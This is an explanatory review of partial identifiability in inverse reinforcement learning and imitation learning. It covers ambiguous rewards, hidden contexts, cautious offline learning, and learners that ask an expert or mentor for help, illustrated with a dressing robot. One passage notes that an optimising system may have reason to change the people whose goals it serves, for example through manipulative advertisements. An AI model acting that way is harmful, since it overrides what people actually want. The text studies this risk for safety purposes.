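Human discounting is a particular problem. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, a pattern that no fixed discount factor can produce. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), Skalse and Abate show that the behaviour of agents with such preferences generally isn't enough to identify the correct optimal policy.

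Another option is to look at how the agent reaches its decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, but Alice calls. Her call fits two rewards that are exact negatives of each other. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want Bob to win and be relying on his confidence.

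Alice's reasoning would show which goal she has. She wants the money if she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, and she wants to lose if she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half. To distinguish these cases, an observer would have to know which part of her reasoning represents the cards and which represents Bob, and that is hard to read from a human brain.

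### Which uses tolerate the remaining ambiguity

Once a learner has a correct model of the expert, the remaining ambiguity about the reward may not matter. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proposes judging this ambiguity by what the learner needs the reward for. If all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same answer for that purpose, the learner can use any of them.

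The full policy of a Boltzmann-rational expert in a known environment provably determines the reward up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode these additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so they affect all policies equally. The other changes how the reward for an action varies across its possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results to continuous states and actions, and adds that the data do not determine the reward where the expert never goes.

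Both changes preserve the ranking of policies in the same environment but can alter it in a new one. Suppose half of all pulls go smoothly, earning a true reward of 1, and half snag, earning 0. Bracing always earns 0.8.

| | Smooth pull | Snag | Average if 50% snag | Average if 51% snag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Another reward that fits | −1,000 | 1,001 | 0.5 | 20.51 |

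On the original ward, both rewards favour bracing, so they predict the same behaviour. If a new fabric raises the share of snags by one percentage point, a robot that optimises the wrong reward will pull every time. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen no matter how similar the two environments are. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's result. A learner that excluded extreme rewards would avoid the failure in this example, but the demonstrations contain no evidence against them.

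Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers experts who value randomness in their choices as well as reward, and whose rewards depend only on the state and action. Observing such an expert in two suitably different environments is typically enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) measure how large an error the ambiguity could cause in a particular use. In a small simulation, a learner used six pieces of feedback to estimate how strongly a person preferred one way of driving to another. The rewards that fitted the feedback put the strength of this preference anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner didn't know which way the person preferred. Most methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits. The true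 value was 0.39, so such a pick could have been wrong by up to 1.01. A learner that doesn't know the true value has to allow for an error of up to 1.64, in case the true reward lies at one end of the range and its pick at the other.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that approximately preserves how one player responds to another, which is a weaker goal than recovering the exact reward. It finds that observing a single fixed pair of policies may not be enough even for this.

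### Copying the behaviour or optimising the goal

A robot that only copies the caregiver braces because the caregiver braced, so it doesn't need data on whether the goal was comfort or pain. As long as the records include every relevant feature, a robot that copies the caregiver exactly gets the same reward the caregiver did, however reward is defined.

Inferring the wrong goal is also harmless if the robot keeps the planner it inferred along with that goal. For example, a robot might conclude that the caregiver wants pain but always picks the worst action for achieving it. If the robot applies that planner to that goal, it will still brace. If it replaces the planner with a better one, it will pull, because pulling achieves the goal of causing pain.

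Copying is safe only in the sense that the robot does no worse than the expert. If the caregiver wanted pain, the copy would fail at it just as the caregiver did, and the half-maximal bound on regret applies to copies too. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often infer a reward because they want a system that outperforms humans or works in new environments. These are the uses where a wrong goal can do damage.

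An optimising system may also have a reason to change the person whose goals it serves. Armstrong and Mindermann mention manipulative advertisements. When people buy the advertised product, a system that assumes they are rational infers that they like it. But the same purchases also fit a different planner, in which the advertisement has overridden what people want.

Copying offers no such protection when contexts are hidden. In the example with two opposite caregivers, a robot can match the records exactly and still treat every patient wrongly.

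| | Unknown planner | Hidden context with unknown frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner knows | the expert's full policy | its average over contexts |
| Assumption about the expert | none | optimal |
| What differs between the explanations | planner and reward | policy, context frequencies and reward |
| A perfect match to the data | does as well as the expert | can have the lowest possible value |

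The rewards are opposites in both cases. In the two-action proof of Theorem 2, r_2 equals 1 − r_1, which is −r_1 plus a constant. But the remedies differ. Assuming that caregivers are competent would rule out the one who wants pain and fails to cause it, but it would not separate the two opposite caregivers, because Theorem 2 already assumes that the expert is optimal. Recording each patient's impairment would separate those two, but it would not show whether a caregiver wanted comfort or pain.

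## What a learner can do when the candidates cannot be told apart

A learner may have to act while several policies still fit the demonstrations. It can choose among them to limit the damage from a wrong guess, or it can look for evidence the demonstrations lack, such as rewards or an expert's answers to questions.

### Drawing one policy per episode

Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest that the learner draw a policy at random from the ambiguity set at the start of each episode, follow it to the end, and then draw again. Their Proposition 1 states what this guarantees. If a share q of the policies in the set are optimal, with value v\*, and the worst policy in the set has value v_min, then

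average value of the draws ≥ q v\* + (1 − q) v_min

The proof is that each policy is equally likely to control an episode, so the expected value is the average of the policies' values. A share q of the policies have value v\*, and the rest have value at least v_min.

In the three-state example with two equally common contexts, the set contains the expert's policy, worth 0.9, and the reversed policy, worth 0. Drawing a candidate at random for each episode therefore earns 0.45 on average, half the optimum, while a learner that commits to one candidate may earn nothing in every episode. No policy can guarantee more than 0.45, because each step after the first earns 1 under exactly one of the true and swapped rewards, so any policy's values under the two rewards add up to 0.9.

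The bound can be much lower than the true average. With ten equally common contexts, five of which favour B, only one of the 252 policies in the set is optimal, so the proposition guarantees an average of at least 0.0036. The true average is 0.45, because every policy in the set has an opposite that is also in the set.

A learner can also get the same value from a single "mean policy". In each state and context, this policy takes each action in proportion to how often the candidates take it there on average, so candidates that spend more time in a state count for more there. If one candidate spends 90% of its time in a state and pulls there, while another spends 10% of its time there and braces, the mean policy pulls 90% of the time in that state, whereas averaging the two candidates' rules would give 50%.

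To build the set, the learner can use the search algorithm from the four-room maze. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the search needs as many iterations as there are policies in the set. With 20 contexts, ten of which favour B, the set has 184,756 policies.

Proposition 1 doesn't remove any ambiguity, and it is useful only if the set contains a good policy. A hidden shift can leave the set without one. In the earlier example where the robot's ward has the reverse mix of patients, the set contains only the opposite of the caregiver's policy, so every draw is wrong for every patient. The robot would do better to choose with equal probability between the policies of the two opposite caregivers, since each fits the records for some mix of patients. It would then be right half the time on any ward.

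### When one bad episode is too many

An average is not very reassuring if a single bad episode does permanent harm. Suppose a robot has to dress ten patients and has two candidate policies, one of which injures every patient. It can draw a policy at random before each session, or draw once and use that policy for all ten patients.

| | Injuries on average | Chance of no injuries | Chance of ten injuries |
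|---|---|---|---|
| Draw before each session | 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Draw once | 5 | 50% | 50% |

Drawing before each session makes the worst total very unlikely, but it also makes at least one injury almost certain. If even one injury would be unacceptable, the method behind Proposition 1 is worse than committing to a single guess.

A third option, like the slow, gentle routine mentioned earlier, may be better than either candidate. Suppose it is worth 0.4 with any patient, while the right routine is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Tossing a coin between the two candidates earns 0.5 on average, so a learner that maximises its average would reject the gentle routine. A learner that maximises its worst-case outcome would choose it and give up 0.1 per patient on average. Under the specification for language models in *SIGMA* (2026), a model should likewise accept a worse expected outcome in return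 for less variance when an action might have irreversible consequences.

This kind of caution requires knowing that the gentle routine is safe. Demonstrations without rewards can't establish that, especially if the expert never used the routine.

### Avoiding actions on which the models disagree

A cautious learner has more information when its records include rewards. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) considers a learner that has a fixed set of such records and cannot experiment. The people who made the recorded decisions saw a context that is missing from the data, and the learner won't see it at deployment either.

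The method uses "compatible worlds", each of which is a full account of the hidden contexts, their frequencies, the rewards, the transitions and the decision-makers' policy that would produce the observed distribution of records. For example, at least two worlds would fit records in which a caregiver pulled in half of the sessions, with 80% success, and braced in the other half, with 60% success.

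| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | all alike | half limited movement, half tremor |
| Caregiver's choice | random | pull for limited movement, brace for tremor |
| Success of pulling | 80% | 80% for limited movement, 20% for tremor |
| Success of bracing | 60% | 60% for both |
| Success if the robot always pulls | 80% | 50% |
| Success if the robot always braces | 60% | 60% |

The worlds agree about bracing but not about pulling. Pace and colleagues call this kind of disagreement "delphic uncertainty". For an estimated value Q and a world w, they separate it from other uncertainty by splitting the variance:

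Var(Q) = E_w[Var(Q | w)] + Var_w(E[Q | w])

The first term covers chance events and errors from limited data. The second is the delphic uncertainty, which remains even with unlimited data.

The learner trains several models of compatible worlds, each with a different design or different assumptions about the hidden context. It averages each action's estimated value across the models, then subtracts λ times the variance of those estimates. A higher λ makes the learner more cautious. If the two worlds above are equally likely, pulling has an average value of 0.65 and a variance of 0.0225, while bracing has a value of 0.6 and no variance. The learner therefore chooses bracing when λ is above about 2.2. The records don't determine λ, so someone has to decide how cautious the learner should be.

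Pace and colleagues tested the method on records of more than 33,000 intensive care stays. The task was to choose doses of fluids and of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. They created hidden contexts by removing variables that had influenced the doctors' decisions. The table compares their method with cloning and with conservative Q-learning, a standard method that is already cautious about actions with little data. Higher scores are better, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals over ten runs. The ratio is the largest factor by which a removed variable changed the probability of a treatment.

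| Removed from the data | Ratio | Cloning | Conservative Q-learning | With the delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 variables | about 200 | 59.6 ± 0.8 | 59.3 ± 0.9 | 62.2 ± 1.0 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 ± 0.5 | 64.4 ± 0.8 | 66.5 ± 0.9 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 ± 0.9 | 59.6 ± 1.7 | 65.7 ± 1.2 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 64.3 ± 0.5 | 67.4 ± 0.7 | 66.8 ± 1.1 |
| Nothing | 1 | 65.4 ± 0.5 | 68.2 ± 0.7 | 67.6 ± 1.1 |

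The penalty helped when the missing variable had strongly influenced treatment, but otherwise the penalty made little difference. These scores were estimated from past records, not measured by treating new patients. They were corrected for the variables that Pace and colleagues had removed, but couldn't be corrected for anything the hospital never recorded. In a separate simulation of sepsis that hid the patient's diabetic status, delphic uncertainty was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effects depended on that status.

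The method limits the harm from a hidden context without revealing the context. It relies on the trained models differing in the ways that matter, but a few models may all share the same mistake. Ruan and colleagues' algorithms avoid sampling models by preparing for the worst case within known bounds. The method also needs an action on which the models agree. In the proof of Theorem 2, each of the two actions is worth 1 under one explanation and 0 under the other, so both receive the same penalty, which gives no reason to prefer either.

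### Reweighting demonstrations when rewards are available

A learner that observes rewards while it acts can eventually find out which candidate is right, even without the demonstrations, but this may take a lot of trial and error. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore use the demonstrations to guide the search.

An obvious way to do this is to maximise the reward minus a penalty for departing from the records:

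v(π) − λ D(d^π_{ρ_o}, d^{π_E}_{ρ_e})

Here D measures the difference between two occupancies, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Under a hidden shift, the penalty can favour the wrong policy. In the earlier example, the caregiver pulled in 75% of sessions, but only 25% of the patients on the robot's ward have limited movement, so the right policy pulls in 25% of sessions. If a correct treatment is worth 1 and D is the difference in the share of pulling, the right policy scores 1 − 0.5λ. A policy that also pulls for two thirds of the patients with a tremor matches the 75% in the records and scores 0.5. For any λ above 1, this second policy scores higher, and the learner would treat half of its patients wrongly.

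Corrective trajectory sampling removes this conflict by changing the weights of the demonstrations. The learner can't reweight the contexts directly, because the records don't include them. But each episode has only one context, so giving more weight to some episodes has the same effect as making their contexts more common. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy at deployment and collect its states, actions and rewards.
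2. Try out different sets of weights on the recorded episodes. Each recorded episode keeps all its steps and gets a single weight.
3. Keep the weights that bring the demonstrations closest to the current policy's behaviour.
4. Train a network to measure the remaining difference, as GAIL's classifier does.
5. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, using the true reward minus a penalty for that difference.

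If 75 of 100 recorded sessions show pulling and the other 25 show bracing, the learner could weight each pulling session by 1/300 and each bracing session by 3/100. Pulling then has a total weight of 25%, as the right policy requires. Tennenholtz and colleagues state in Proposition 2 that suitable weights exist in the limit of infinite data, provided that every context found at deployment also occurs in the demonstrations.

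The learner can't infer from the weights which patients need which routine. The opposite caregiver's policy would pull in 75% of sessions on the robot's ward, so it matches the original records with equal weights and also gets no penalty. Only the rewards distinguish the two policies, so the learner has to use them to find out which patients need which routine. The demonstrations still help by showing which routines the expert used and by discouraging behavior that no mixture of recorded episodes resembles, such as dropping the sleeve on the floor.

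Finding the weights is itself hard. Tennenholtz and colleagues describe drawing sets of weights at random, but with 100 episodes the weight would nearly always be spread too evenly. The 25 bracing sessions would get a total weight of 25% on average, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, but the right policy needs them to get 75%. In their experiments, Tennenholtz and colleagues used an optimisation program limited to 10,000 trials.

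A policy's score is its reward minus its penalty. According to Theorem 4, the procedure comes within ε of the best possible score using on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, so halving the permitted error could take 16 times as many. The penalty is never negative and is zero for the optimal policy, so a policy within ε of the best score is also within ε of the highest reward. The theorem assumes that the reinforcement learning in step 5 becomes more accurate over time, with an error of at most 1/√k in round k.

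The theorem does not show that demonstrations speed up learning. Tennenholtz and colleagues leave that question open and offer experiments instead. They simulated a robot that feeds, dresses or bathes a disabled patient, or gives them a drink. The hidden context included the patient's body size, impairment and preferences about how the robot should touch them. The share of the expert's patients who came from an altered population was 30% in the milder shift and 80% in the stronger one. Each result is an average over five runs.

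In all four tasks, learners with demonstrations found better policies than the same algorithm without them, even without correcting the weights. The size of the shift mattered a lot in feeding, drinking and dressing, where the patient's build and movements change the position of the goal. Correcting the weights could improve the results considerably. In the recommender simulation, where imitation alone had learned a catastrophic policy, a learner that also had rewards could benefit from the demonstrations despite a strong shift.

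The set-up of the care tasks favoured demonstrations. The expert had trained with a reward that included the distance to the goal, which the learner's reward left out. Some of the benefit of demonstrations may therefore have come from information about progress that a better reward would also have supplied.

If the learner can see the context and its mistakes are tolerable, it can use rewards to work out which policy suits which context, under any hidden shift. Suppose four groups of patients each need a different one of four known routines, and a robot must match them by trial and error. If it tests one group at a time and skips routines already matched to other groups, it will treat three patients wrongly on average and six at worst.

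### Asking the expert

The robot could avoid those mistakes by asking the caregiver what to do for one patient in each of three groups. The fourth group must then need the remaining routine.

In the three-state example, one answer is enough to identify the expert's whole policy, because the learner knows which context the answer applies to. The learner sees that it is in context 1 and asks where to go. If the expert says B, the reversed policy is wrong, because it would go to C. The records show that the expert sometimes goes to C, and a deterministic expert that goes to B in context 1 can only go to C in context 2. The learner doesn't need to know how common either context was in the demonstrations.

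An expert's time is limited, so a learner has to decide when to ask. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that asks more often when its explanations of the expert disagree. It keeps a list of possible models of the expert and gives each one a weight, which rises when the model predicts the expert's actions well. At every step it does the following:

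1. It selects the models with the highest weights. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the total weight of all models at least as likely as itself, so a smaller α lets in more models.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any selected model gives.
3. It acts with those probabilities and uses whatever probability remains to let the expert choose.

| | Pull | Brace | Ask |
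|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 of the expert | 70% | 30% | |
| Model 2 of the expert | 60% | 40% | |
| Imitator | 60% | 30% | 10% |

In the three-state example, the two models never give probability to the same action, so the lower of their two probabilities is zero for every action and the imitator is certain to ask. The answer rules out one model, and the imitator can then act alone.

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulation of a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three demanding clients. There were 531,441 possible models of the agent's habits. Clients left if their recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 32,768 time steps, which would include about 12,300 requests, the imitator queried the agent an average of about 487 times. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

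The theory makes fewer assumptions than most work on imitation. The environment never has to restart, and both it and the expert may behave randomly and depend on the whole history. If w is the initial weight of the correct model, that model stays among the selected ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The chance of asking at each step also falls towards zero, because the expected sum of its cubes is at most

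s = |A| α^(−3) (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of actions.

Their Theorem 5 deals with harm. If the expert would cause some event within t steps with probability p, the imitator causes it while the correct model stays selected with probability at most

t²s / (L − 3 ln ln(1 + e^(L/3)))³, where L = ln(t²s / 27p)

This bound approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, two equally likely models and α = 0.005, s is 960 million. Even for a single step, the bound is below 1 only if p is less than about 10^(−428), so it is useless for an event that the expert would cause once in a million attempts. For an event that the expert would never cause, the bound is zero, so the imitator's total risk is at most α/w, which is 1% here.

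These guarantees hold only if the correct model is on the list and α is well below that model's initial weight. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a real expert may not match any model exactly, and that they can't offer general guidance on estimating the weight.

Answers show what the expert does, not why, so telling opposite goals apart would still take an assumption about the expert's rationality.

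### When the learner cannot see the context

Asking the expert which action to take stops helping if the imitator can't see the context that the expert sees. In the three-state example, the expert would answer B in half of the episodes and C in the other half, which the demonstrations already showed. An imitator like Cohen and colleagues' would infer that the expert chooses between B and C at random, with equal probability. Once its models all made this prediction, it would stop asking and choose the same way, and its value would fall from 0.9 to 0.45.

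The theorem on harm doesn't cover this case because it assumes that an action has the same effects whether the expert or the imitator chooses it. In the earlier example, where pulling an arm that has a tremor makes it shake, the caregiver's pulls never cause shaking, but the imitator's sometimes would.

The imitator could ask about the context instead, for example whether the patient has a tremor. It could also look for the missing information itself. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* illustrates this with two doors, one hiding treasure and the other a tiger. Opening the treasure door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger door gives −100. Listening at the doors gives −1 and, in the simplest version, always reveals where the tiger is. The expert already knows, so the demonstrations never include listening. Before discounting, an imitator that opens each door as often as the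 expert does gets −45 on average, while one that listens first gets 9.

The method infers the value of the treasure and the tiger from the demonstrations. It can't infer the penalty for listening in the same way, so its designer has to supply a prior belief about it. In this example, listening is better than opening a door at random as long as the penalty is less than 55. The method therefore addresses the missing context at deployment, but it assumes that the rewards don't depend on the context, that the learner can practise in a simulator and that the prior is reasonable.

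### Asking before an irreversible mistake

Some mistakes cannot be corrected once the learner discovers them. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner with no other information can find out which is which only by trying one and risking permanently low reward.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. It measures success by the probability of never causing a catastrophe, which is the product of the probabilities of avoiding one at each step. A low average risk is not enough by this measure, because a 0.1% risk at each step gives a 63% risk over 1,000 steps.

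Their first result is that, in the worst case, a learner that asks the mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one. But the learner can ask ever more rarely while its total risk approaches the mentor's if two conditions hold. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, and advice must carry over between similar situations. The second condition means that if a mentor's action is right in one state, using it in another increases the risk by at most a constant L times the distance between the states.

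*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to learners that must also earn rewards. Its algorithm first predicts which action the mentor would take. It then looks for a state within distance ε of the current one in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If it finds none, it asks for help and follows the mentor's advice. Otherwise it acts alone, though it occasionally asks anyway to improve its predictions.

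A learner can address this ambiguity by asking for advice in unfamiliar states. In the mountain ledge example, a careful expert's records never show what to do at the edge. Techniques such as action chunking can limit how errors grow in some systems, but they don't show what to do there either. A robot that reached the edge for the first time would recognise the state as unfamiliar and ask before moving.

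The guarantee compares the rewards of the learner and the mentor when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. If the learner enters Hell at the first step, the reward it loses at every later step therefore counts against it. Some earlier analyses compare the learner only with the best it could still do after its mistakes, so they would count a learner in Hell as successful.

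Plaut and colleagues prove that both the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor a question approach zero as the number of steps T grows. They believe this is the first such result for environments with irreversible mistakes and infinitely many states. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the learner's performance is only guaranteed to approach the mentor's.

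The number of questions can still be very large. Ignoring constant factors, it grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. For a million steps, this gives about 32,000 questions with one dimension and 534,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting from existing records could considerably reduce the number of questions.

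The learner also has to measure distances perfectly and observe the whole state. A dressing robot that can't see impairments would treat two patients with the same arm position as identical. Suppose it asks about a patient with limited movement and the caregiver tells it to pull. If the next patient has a tremor but the same arm position, the robot will measure zero distance between the two states and may pull without asking.
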